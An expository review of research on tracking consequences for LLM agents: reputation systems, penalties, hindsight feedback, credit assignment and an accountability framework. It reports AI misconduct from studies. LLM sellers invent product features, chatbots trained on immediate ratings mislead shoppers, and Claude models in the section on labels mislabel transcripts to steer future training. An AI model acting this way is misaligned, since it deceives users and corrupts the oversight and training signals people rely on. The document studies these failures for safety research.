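In the purchase case, the business has a record of the losses that each agent helped to cause. If it lets other companies' agents read this record, they might refuse to deal with data agent A, pay it less, or give it less access to their systems. If A or its supplier expects this, careful work becomes more profitable.

A business that moves work to the agent with the better record may see fewer errors even if no agent has improved. Suppose A gets 10% of its figures wrong and B gets 2% wrong. If they split the work equally, the overall error rate is 6%. If the business gives B nine-tenths of the work, the rate falls to 2.8%, although both agents behave as before. If A instead becomes as careful as B, the rate falls to 2%, and A's other customers benefit too. Moving the work helps only while a better agent is available, and A can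 still make the same errors elsewhere.

### When helping pays

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because others will then be more likely to help you. It can work between strangers who never meet again, as long as their later partners can find out what each of them did.

For example, data agent A might notice an error in another company's price list. Warning that company's agent costs A 1 dollar in computing time and saves the company 4 dollars. If A stays silent, it saves the dollar, but the next agent that could help A may know about this and refuse. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition that Nowak and Sigmund derived in 1998 for when helping pays:

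q × b > c, or q > c/b

Helping benefits an agent when q > c/b, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit of receiving help, and q is the chance that a partner knows the agent's record. With c = 1 dollar and b = 4 dollars, partners must know the record in more than a quarter of encounters. If they know it in only a fifth, A saves 1 dollar by staying silent and loses an expected 80 cents.

Agents must also value the future enough. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that cooperation can last in an endless game where everyone sees every action if γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the value of the next round relative to this one. Combining this with the condition on q gives roughly γ × q > c/b. If c/b is 1/4, an agent that values the next round half as much as this one will help only if partners know its record in more than half of encounters.

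If all the agents know when the game will end, cooperation fails. No agent has a reason to help in the last round, so none has a reason to protect a good record in the round before, and so on back to the start. A data agent whose supplier plans to retire it next week likewise has little reason to protect its record. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even in an endless game, because an agent gains nothing by helping if all the others always refuse.

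### Mistaken and private records

Mistakes in the record weaken the link between conduct and reward. If 10% of marks are wrong, an agent that helps gets a good mark 90% of the time, and one that refuses gets a good mark 10% of the time. Helping then raises the chance of a good mark by 80 percentage points instead of 100, so q, the chance that others know the record, must exceed 0.25/0.8, or about 31%. If 30% of marks are wrong, q must exceed 62.5%. Once 37.5% are wrong, helping brings no net gain even if everyone knows the record.

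Behaviour also depends on the rule for giving marks. The simplest rule, image scoring, counts every refusal as bad, including a refusal to help a known cheat. If A gets a bad mark by mistake and B refuses to help A, B gets a bad mark too, and so does C for refusing to help B. Agents would have to help cheats to keep a good record, which would remove the penalty for cheating.

Vallinder and Hughes describe another weakness of image scoring. While there are no cheats, agents that help everyone do as well as agents that check records first. The indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common, and a cheat that arrives later is rarely refused help.

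More successful rules also depend on the partner's record. A good agent loses its good mark if it refuses a good partner, but keeps it if it refuses a bad one. Researchers have identified eight such rules, known as the "leading eight", that reliably support cooperation between pairs.

These rules work best when everyone uses the same record. Suppose each observer independently mistakes a good agent for a bad one 5% of the time. Two observers will then disagree about a good agent 9.5% of the time. If agent B thinks agent A is bad and refuses to help it, but agent C thinks A is good, C will give B a bad mark for following the rule. A shared public record prevents such disagreements, but then everyone acts on the same mistakes.

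Cooperation is harder to sustain in groups than in pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models groups whose members can each contribute 1 unit to a pool. The total grows by a fixed factor, and all members share it equally. In a group of three with a factor of 1.1, a member gets back only about 0.37 of each unit it contributes. Even so, 128 combinations of a marking rule and a strategy sustained more than 90% of the highest possible payoff.

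All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members contribute if all the others have good records, but a good member stops contributing if exactly one of the others has a bad record. One mistaken bad mark can therefore stop cooperation in the whole group. In the model, reducing mistaken bad marks raised cooperation much more than reducing mistaken good ones.

In 12 of the 128 combinations, the population can also get stuck with almost everyone marked bad, because agents marked bad have few ways to earn good marks when partners marked good are rare. A system that tracks consequences should therefore give agents a way to recover that doesn't depend on partners marked good being willing to deal with them.

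Wei and colleagues also examined how LLMs judge such situations. When the models had more information about the group, they moved towards punishing others by refusing to contribute, but they did not follow the whole principle.

### Evidence from eBay and heart surgery

A good record can raise the price a seller gets. For *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established seller of vintage postcards sell matched sets of cards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his usual name. In a smaller experiment, one or two bad ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller.

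At that rate, the established name is worth about 80 dollars on 1,000 dollars of sales. If careful work costs a supplier more than this, the higher price alone won't cover it. The experiment tested how buyers respond to a record, but not whether the record made the seller more honest, because the same person sold similar cards under every name.

Publishing records of surgery changed conduct, but partly in a harmful way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with patients elsewhere and found that the operations shifted towards healthier patients after publication began.

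The reports also led to patients being better matched to hospitals. Overall, however, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

### Avoiding difficult work

Agents could refuse tasks that might damage their records. Suppose an agent earns 5 dollars for each order it checks, and each failure on its record costs it 40 dollars in future business. It fails on 2% of routine orders and 20% of confusing ones. The expected loss is 80 cents for a routine order and 8 dollars for a confusing one, so the agent would make more money by refusing confusing orders.

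If half the orders are confusing, refusing them raises the checker's success rate from 89% to 98%. But the business may be worse off, because the confusing orders then go to a weaker checker or go out unchecked.

Adjusting for difficulty can remove this incentive. If a typical checker fails on 25% of confusing orders, the system could credit the checker with 10 dollars' worth of reputation (25% of 40) for accepting one. Adding its 5-dollar fee and subtracting the expected damage of 8 dollars, the checker would gain 7 dollars on average by taking the order.

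But the surgery reports already adjusted for how ill patients were. A surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses, and a checker that reads an order may notice problems that the order's category doesn't reflect. The business could therefore record refusals as well as failures, and assign some orders at random. None of the LLM-agent experiments described below let agents turn down harder tasks, so they don't show whether LLM agents would do so.

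### Copying successful strategies

Vallinder and Hughes tested indirect reciprocity with three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each group had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent started with 10 units and wrote its own strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount.

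No two agents met twice. A donor saw what share of the recipient's units the recipient had last given away, and could follow the chain of earlier donors as far back as three rounds. After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest, read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude agents. The first generation in those runs gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation failed. Cooperation rose only slightly among Gemini agents, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. One tenth-generation GPT-4o agent's strategy was to start by giving 6%, while a Claude agent's was to start at 62% and give less to recipients that had given little.

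When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less in the Claude groups and not at all in the Gemini groups. When donors were also given the option to pay to destroy a recipient's units, Claude agents almost never used it and ended up richer on average than without it, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

The improvement across generations came from removing poor performers and copying successful strategies. Each agent kept one strategy for a whole generation, although that strategy could include responses to others' records. The experiment therefore supports a claim about populations of agents, such as those in a market where customers replace their suppliers, but it doesn't show that a stingy agent becomes generous after others refuse to help it.

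### Cooperating before any penalty

Zhu and colleagues tested individual conduct more directly. In their main game, a donor decides whether to help a recipient it will never meet again. In one version, only these two agents know what the donor did. In the other, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to strong criticism. Each agent's instructions are to maximize its own long-term reward in a game with no fixed end.

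This is how often agents on each model helped:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The computer paired agents at random, so good agents could not avoid bad ones. The agents therefore changed their behaviour. The DeepSeek agents in reasoning mode always helped, so no one ever punished them for refusing, and they must have acted on what they expected to happen.

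The results depend on the incentives the agents were told about. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with messages, but several chat models often helped anyway. The scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good conduct would last for months.

The content of the messages also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply. Explaining the numbers helped, but several models still cooperated less than with full messages.

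In another test, one agent always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less, which limited what it could take from them. But the experiment fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so it could not reform.

### Choosing partners and changing conduct

In other experiments, agents can choose their partners, which makes it harder to tell why cooperation rises. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents described one another's reputations in words and with a number from −1 to 1. They could gossip and decide whom to keep dealing with.

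Ren and colleagues used three situations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a cheat gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. In the second situation, agents decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gives money to another agent, which may or may not share the proceeds as promised. These are the average rates of cooperation in the last five rounds:

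| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little when agents already kept reputations. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving test was positive, so it may have done little to warn agents about bad partners.

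In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the instructions described half the agents as selfish and half as altruistic. The 93% cooperation rate alone doesn't show that the selfish agents reformed. Even if they never cooperated and the altruistic agents always did, the rate could reach 93% if the altruistic agents made about 13 times as many choices because nobody wanted to deal with the selfish ones. But with neither reputations nor gossip, cooperation was only 9%, so most of the altruistic agents' choices must have been uncooperative too. RepuNet may have worked partly by letting cooperative agents keep cooperating without being exploited.

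The energy-saving test gives better evidence of reform, because each agent decided for itself whether to take part. The instructions described at least ten of the 20 agents as putting their own comfort first. If the 85% participation rate covers all 20, about 17 agents took part, including at least seven of these ten. Conversation might have persuaded some of them, but only 29% of agents took part when they could gossip but kept no reputations.

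Ren and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Penalties for dishonest sellers

Online marketplaces can lower a seller's rating when buyers complain, but some complaints are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which LLM agents wrote product listings. The agents often invented features to attract buyers. Competitive pressure led them to do this in 63–80% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, even when they were instructed to be honest.

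The marketplace in this simulation cannot check the products, so it relies on complaints. With a flat penalty, honest sellers lose reputation too. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, each round's penalty equals the complaint rate, and a seller recovers a fifth of the gap between its reputation and the maximum of 1 each round. An honest seller's reputation then settles at 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75.

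The proposed penalty, CARP, ignores a small share of complaints and is stricter with highly rated sellers:

penalty = k × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and k scales the penalty. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate receives no penalty. If 20% of buyers complain, the penalty is 0.35k for a seller with reputation 0.5 and 0.575k for one with reputation 1.

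Highly rated sellers face a larger penalty because buyers may trust them too much to notice a lie. In choosing λ, Yang and colleagues assumed that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. They did not measure this ratio, so a real marketplace would need its own estimate.

Honest sellers lost none of their sales under CARP, compared with 9% under a strong flat penalty and 4% under the Beta score. They lost 11% under CARP without its allowance for mistaken complaints.

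The allowance leaves room for some lying. If misled buyers complain 30% of the time and satisfied ones 5%, a seller could invent a tenth of its added claims and still have a complaint rate of only 7.5%. When Yang and colleagues told LLM sellers to exploit the allowance, the sellers invented 47–77% of their added claims, far more than the allowance permits. They misled 24–35% of buyers, and their ratings fell. Yang and colleagues calculated that, at the simulation's usual complaint rates, a seller that stayed just within the allowance would keep its rating but mislead only about 2% of buyers.

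### Why a lower rating was not enough

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the penalty made the sellers themselves more honest. They used Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash in four conditions:

- no penalty
- no penalty, with a neutral note about reviewing the last listing
- the CARP penalty, with the same neutral note
- the CARP penalty, with a note that the seller's rating and sales had fallen because of its last change, which it should reverse.

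The penalty with the neutral note barely reduced how often sellers made things up, even though they could see their ratings and knew that sales depended on them. Lower ratings still protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales.

Sellers invented fewer product features only when they were given the note about the last change in their rating. When this note stayed in a seller's instructions after the first fall in its rating, the rate of invention dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only in rounds after a fall, sellers started inventing features again once their ratings recovered.

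Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because no group received the same note without a penalty. The note also told sellers what to do, so they might have obeyed it even if their ratings had never fallen. The results show that a worse rating was not enough by itself to change sellers' behaviour, and that a message linking the rating to a particular action made a large difference.

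It was less effective to remind some sellers in every round of the general rule that false claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. They still invented about half of their added claims, compared with 6–31% for sellers that received the specific note. In the purchase case, it may therefore help to tell data agent A which figure caused the loss, as well as lowering its score. The business would first need to identify that figure fairly reliably, because A might otherwise change something that had worked well.

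None of these four experiments used a model released in 2026. Newer models may understand incentives better, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more honest. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models cooperated when it benefited them and mostly refused when it didn't, so a more capable agent might also be better at finding out when nobody will notice a lie.

### Restricting access

Some systems aim mainly to protect other agents. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent has a "local watchdog" that estimates how reliable its partners are and isolates those that seem malicious. This can keep bad information out of a shared task without making its source any more reliable.

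Loss of access can also be part of a formal penalty. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that can take an agent's deposit, withdraw its permissions or limit its part in future tasks. The system can impose such limits before any harm occurs if a model predicts that the agent is likely to misbehave.

Early limits may prevent a loss, but they can weaken the incentive to behave well. Suppose the system restricts data agent A because its activity resembles that of agents that later cheated. If the restriction stays even when A's figures are all correct, A's supplier gains nothing by keeping them correct. Small, easily checked orders would give A a way to regain its access.

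## Feeding outcomes back into training and memory

The business in the purchase case can also try to change data agent A directly, instead of waiting for A or its supplier to react to a bad record. The business can add a note about the wrong figure to A's memory. The supplier can change the reward A learns from, or retrain the model.

### Memory, reward and retraining

An LLM agent's memory is text that the system stores and adds to the model's instructions in later sessions. After the loss, the business might store this note: "The last figure left out returned goods. Include them before reporting." The model's weights stay the same, so the note works only if the system retrieves it and the model follows it. If the system retrieves the note for 80% of relevant orders and the agent follows it in 90% of those cases, the note prevents 72% of repeat errors.

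The improvement can end when the note disappears, as it did for some sellers in the marketplace simulation by Yang and colleagues.

A reward is a number that a learning algorithm tries to increase. If data agent A learns while it works, its supplier can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever a wrong figure causes a loss. But an LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so a lower reward has no effect until the supplier next trains the model. Later learning can also undo the improvement if the penalty ends and careless work takes less effort.

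Retraining changes the weights themselves, for example by training the model on corrected versions of its mistakes.

| Channel | Who can use it | How long the change lasts | Which copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | Whoever controls the memory | Until someone deletes the note or the system stops retrieving it | Copies that read the same memory |
| Changed reward | Whoever trains the agent | While the reward applies, and afterwards until new learning undoes it | Copies that learn from it or receive the resulting weights |
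| Retraining | Whoever controls the weights | Until further training overrides it or the supplier switches models | Copies that load the new weights |

A note in the business's own memory would not affect any of the forty copies that A's supplier runs for other customers, but retraining could affect all of them. If the supplier later switched to another company's model, the retraining would be lost, while the note would still be usable.

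A mistaken correction also does more harm when it affects more customers. If the inventory database turns out to have caused the error, the business can delete its note, but retraining the model may already have made a needless change for every customer. It seems sensible to start with a note and retrain only when several losses appear to come from the same fault.

### Feedback before the outcome is known

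Suppose the supplier retrains data agent A every week on ratings that customers give at delivery. By the time the business discovers its loss on day ten, the supplier has already trained A on a good rating for the wrong figure.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, has a similar weakness. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If they judge advice before acting on it, they have to predict how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

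immediate rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here, s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. b(s) is the user's belief after the conversation, which the model can influence. P(s) comes from a separate prediction of the world that does not use what the model told the user.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none is available. A satisfactory purchase is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one television has 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. An honest answer leads to no purchase and 0 points. The lie therefore scores higher on immediate feedback, but it scores −1 once the customer finds out that the television lacks 8K.

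Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared two conversations. Under RLHS, the model was shown whether the product met the customer's requirement before it made the comparison.

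With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots with 200 people:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
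| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers decided to return the product. A marketplace that collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and ranked the worse one slightly higher.

Retraining can improve or worsen behaviour it doesn't target. Training on shopping advice also changed scores on TrustLLM, a set of tests for truthfulness and other qualities. The original model averaged 0.44 for avoiding false statements, compared with 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after RLHS. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after RLHS.

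Hindsight was unusually easy to simulate for the shop, because a table already showed whether each television had 8K. A simulation of the purchase case would have to predict the actual stock. If it assumed that the inventory database was always right, a data agent that copied an outdated count would receive good feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the reward for misleading people, because the model's answers cannot influence it. But an agent still can't learn about consequences that the simulation omits. The researchers also acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more flexible simulations.

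The business could train on simulated outcomes immediately, then compare them with real losses as those appear and correct the simulation where it was wrong.

### Training agents that work as a team

If several agents train together, each needs feedback on its own contribution. Many developers train LLMs with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward R of each attempt with the group's average:

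advantage = (R − average) / standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if they were part of an attempt with a positive advantage. Suppose the three agents in the purchase case process an order four times, losing $900 in one attempt and nothing in the other three. The successful attempts each have an advantage of about 0.58, and the failed one has an advantage of about −1.73. If every agent is assigned its attempt's advantage, a checker that approves everything without looking gets the same credit for the successful attempts as the agents that did the work.

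*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that an early adaptation of GRPO to teams uses a shared reward and does not directly address free-riding. With enough attempts, training could still reveal that the team does better when the checker looks, but in a small sample the other agents' good or bad luck can hide this.

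Training can also become unstable if agents have separate rewards but the algorithm compares them all with one average. Suppose a data agent's rewards are 0.8 or 1.0, and the checker's are 0.2 or 0.4 because its job is harder. Against a shared average of 0.6, even the data agent's worse action looks good, and even the checker's better action looks bad. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) reports that the paper on Dr. MAS, a 2026 training method, identifies this shared average as the cause of the instability. Comparing each agent's rewards with its own average solves the problem in this example. But it doesn't identify lazy agents if all agents receive the same team reward.

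Several newer methods estimate individual contributions:

- CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), compares the team's result with an estimate of the result without one agent's contribution. It adapts the comparison to each agent's role and often needs little extra text generation.
- SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), bases rewards on Shapley values. An earlier proposal, *Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), had described turning such shares into training signals as an open challenge.
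- HCAPO judges earlier actions in the light of what happened later, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).
- Other methods ask a language model to rate each action, or measure how much one agent's message changes the decisions that follow.

Influence and value are different, though. If the checker accepts whatever data agent A reports, A's wrong figure has a large influence on the order and should receive a penalty.

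If the trace contains everything that affects the next step, developers can restart the agents from a recorded point, change one action and observe what happens instead of estimating it. *The Trace Is the State* uses such reruns to assign credit. Reruns work for agents that solve a puzzle by exchanging text. In the purchase case, the trace leaves out the stock on the shelves and the supplier's response, so a rerun would need a simulation of both.

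The choice of rule also affects how quickly agents learn. Under the difference reward, neither data agent in the purchase case learns anything from the loss, although each would learn from losses in which the other was right. Shapley values give all three agents some feedback.

All these methods assume that someone can train the whole team. If the data agents and the checker come from competing companies, the business can calculate each agent's share, but it cannot make those companies use the results in training.

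### The Adaptive Accountability Framework

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, combines the steps of consequence tracking in a single loop, called the Adaptive Accountability Framework (AAF). "MAS" stands for multi-agent systems. The framework is meant to run while agents are working:

1. Record. At every step, each agent produces a 40-byte record containing the time, its identity, its reward, and hashes of what it observed and did. Servers combine the records into a tamper-evident ledger and sign it every 256 steps.
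2. Link. The system tests whether recent events help predict each new one. If an earlier event does, the system draws an arrow from it to the new event. The arrows form an influence graph.
3. Attribute. The system uses the graph to give each agent a responsibility share.
4. Detect. A separate test watches for lasting changes in a measure of harm, such as inequality or the length of a queue.
5. Intervene. After an alarm, the system penalizes or restricts the agents with the largest responsibility shares. Their next actions produce new records, and the loop starts again.

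The test in the fourth step, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the measure exceeds its normal level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ − δ)

Zₜ is the current measurement, μ is its normal level, and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. Suppose agents normally make 10 greedy requests per step, the allowance is 1, and the alarm threshold is 12. If greedy requests rise to 14 per step, the total grows by 3 per step and sets off the alarm on the fourth step. A single step with 14 requests would add only 3, which is too little to set off the alarm. The framework also adjusts the threshold over time to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen level.

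Alqithami gives two rules for attribution. The formal description of the problem uses a Shapley-style value, estimated from a sample of possible groups of agents. The design itself uses a simpler rule that follows the arrows in the influence graph back from a harmful event:

share of agent i = Σ 0.8^(length of each path from agent i) / the same sum for all agents

Agents with shorter paths to the event receive larger shares. For 25 steps after an alarm, the system subtracts an amount proportional to each agent's share from that agent's reward. This is the framework's form of reward shaping, which means changing a reward to guide learning.

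If an agent receives two penalties within 100 seconds, the system adds a policy patch, a small program that blocks actions that break the rule. If agents seem to be colluding, the system weakens the communication links between them. After three separate alarms within 300 seconds, it freezes the agents' learning rates and calls in a human operator.

Alqithami tested the framework in two simple games with 10, 50 or 100 agents, which are small learning programs rather than LLM agents. In one game, agents request parts of a limited resource, and an excessive request counts as a compromised interaction. In the other, they contribute to a shared pot, and contributing too little counts as a compromised interaction. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents become adversarial at step 200.

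Alqithami tested nine methods in 324 combinations of game, number of agents and other settings, called regimes. The full framework was used in 9,720 of the 87,480 simulated runs. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of regimes. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the agents' total reward hardly changed. With adversarial agents present, the typical delay before an alarm was 71 steps. When 10% of agents were adversarial, the top-ranked attribution was correct 97% of the time.

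### What produced the improvement

Alqithami also tested parts of the framework separately. These are the shares of compromised interactions in the resource game without adversarial agents:

| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Detection only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Patches only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
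| Full framework | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Fixed limit on requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Patches account for nearly all of the improvement. Penalties alone did no better than ordinary learning, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that reward shaping is enough. In this test, the framework mainly worked by blocking bad actions, so there is little evidence that agents learned from the consequences.

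With 50 or 100 agents, most interactions were still compromised. In a separate test without adversarial agents, the reduction shrank to 6.2% with 200 agents and 1.5% with 500. When 5% of agents were adversarial, the reductions were 9.3% and 4.1%, respectively. The conference version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), had claimed that interventions "prevent harmful collusion or hoarding" in over 90% of configurations. The later results support the weaker claim that the framework usually reduces such behaviour somewhat.

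The fixed limit prevented every violation and gave agents a higher total reward with less inequality. It had an advantage because the designers knew exactly which requests were excessive. The framework would be more useful for harms that nobody can define in advance, but these games did not test that.

### Whether the attributions and guarantees hold

The influence graph depends on Granger tests, which check whether earlier values of one series help predict another, not whether one causes the other. Suppose both data agents copy the inventory database, but A always reports a minute before B. A's figures then predict B's, so the graph could contain an arrow from A to B even though correcting A's figures would not change B's.

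Alqithami sets a threshold for the tests, meant to limit the chance of ever adding a false arrow. The published proof relies on the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on being equal to 1, but this sum grows without bound, so the proof does not establish the guarantee.

The path rule can also give quite different results from the Shapley value. In the purchase case, the checker is one arrow away from the order and each data agent is two arrows away. Among these three agents, the checker's share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.64), or about 38%. It would owe 346 dollars and each data agent 277, instead of 600 and 150 under the Shapley value. The path rule also doesn't account for whether an agent behaved correctly. If B had reported the right figure and the checker had still used it, B would owe the same 277 dollars.

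The 0.97 accuracy covers only runs in which the system produced an attribution score. If a fifth of runs had no score, the system would have ranked an adversarial agent first in about 78% of all runs. The 0.97 accuracy also reflects only whether the top-ranked agent was adversarial, whereas a 100-agent run at this level has ten adversarial agents.

The right answers were known in the simulator because Alqithami had chosen which agents would misbehave and when. Real networks have no list of which agents caused which failures, and even experts who read the traces of failed LLM agents often disagree about which one was responsible. A business could test the framework by planting errors in a copy of its own system, but accuracy on planted errors may not carry over to ordinary ones.

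The framework's main theorem sets a ceiling on the long-run share of compromised interactions:

ceiling = αH / (λH − g)

Here α is the rate of false alarms, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is its size, and g is the most that adversarial agents can expect to gain per step. The theorem requires only that λH exceed g. With α = 0.05, H = 25, g = 1 and λ = 0.05, this condition holds, but the ceiling on the share of compromised interactions is 1.25 / 0.25 = 5, or 500%. A share can't exceed 100%, so this ceiling is uninformative. Doubling λ to 0.1 lowers the ceiling to 83%, which would still allow most interactions to be compromised.

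The ceiling falls below 100% only if λH − g is greater than αH. The argument also depends on penalties discouraging adversarial agents, but penalties did not discourage ordinary agents in the separate test. The simulations used an unsigned log, so they did not test whether the ledger would withstand tampering.

### Labels that change with their purpose

Feeding outcomes back into training often requires labeling what an agent did, and language models increasingly do the labeling. Liang and colleagues used one to compare conversations, and some methods for training teams of agents use one to rate individual actions.

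Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that a model's labels can depend on the effect it expects them to have. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, they asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In each transcript, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was that it had not complied.

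Several Claude models mislabeled the same transcripts much more often when told that correct labels would help train future models not to refuse than when told that correct labels would have the opposite effect. In some cases, the model acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then cited the effect on training as a reason to label it as compliance.

Under a stricter definition of compliance, models gave wrong labels much less often, but several often declined to give a label. When Lynch and colleagues added an explicit option to decline, many models used it, but some still gave wrong labels. The effect also appeared in a small test in which a model completed a whole audit before labelling the result.

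These experiments show that a model can label the same evidence differently depending on how it expects the label to be used. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the results don't show that models from other companies are more reliable in general. They also don't show that an agent would hide an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong stock figure, to avoid retraining.

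### Records that agents keep themselves

This matters for any system where agents label their own outcomes or one another's. If the checker knows that the label "missed an error" will lead to its retraining, the business cannot assume that the label depends only on what happened. Collecting more labels would not solve the problem if they are all biased in the same direction.

Hiding the purpose of the labels may help, but a model can infer it from its instructions or the kind of work it is doing. The business can instead measure the effect by having the checker label the same traces under different stated uses. If the checker labels 80 of 100 traces as errors when told the labels are for a summary, and 50 when told they are for retraining, at least 30 labels differ between the two conditions. Repeating each condition would show how much of this difference is ordinary variation.

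Agents that write their own memory notes could introduce the same kind of bias. For example, a data agent that reported a wrong figure might write that the checker should have caught it, and later sessions would read this as the lesson. Each note should therefore link to the original trace, and someone other than the agent should be able to correct it.

Facts from outside the agents, such as the loss in the business's accounts or a later count of the stock, are safer to use when available. The business still needs a person or a different model to judge who caused the loss, with the option to say that the evidence is unclear. A different model may not be neutral, since the Claude models changed their labels to protect another model's behaviour. People should therefore still check a sample of its judgements.

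## Who bears the consequence, the agent or its principal

Recovering the 900 dollars in the purchase case would not necessarily make any agent more careful. Hu and Rong argue that accountability requires the consequence to reach the system that will act next, and that current LLM agents cannot receive it.

### From identifying an agent to changing it

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Accountability needs consequences that constrain the actor afterwards. Identifying data agent A as the source of a wrong figure does not constrain it.
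2. The main theories of punishment all assume that the offender continues to exist. Deterrence needs someone who expects to bear the penalty, and rehabilitation needs someone to reform. Retribution has to fall on whoever committed the act. Incapacitation, such as imprisonment, has to restrain whoever would otherwise offend again.
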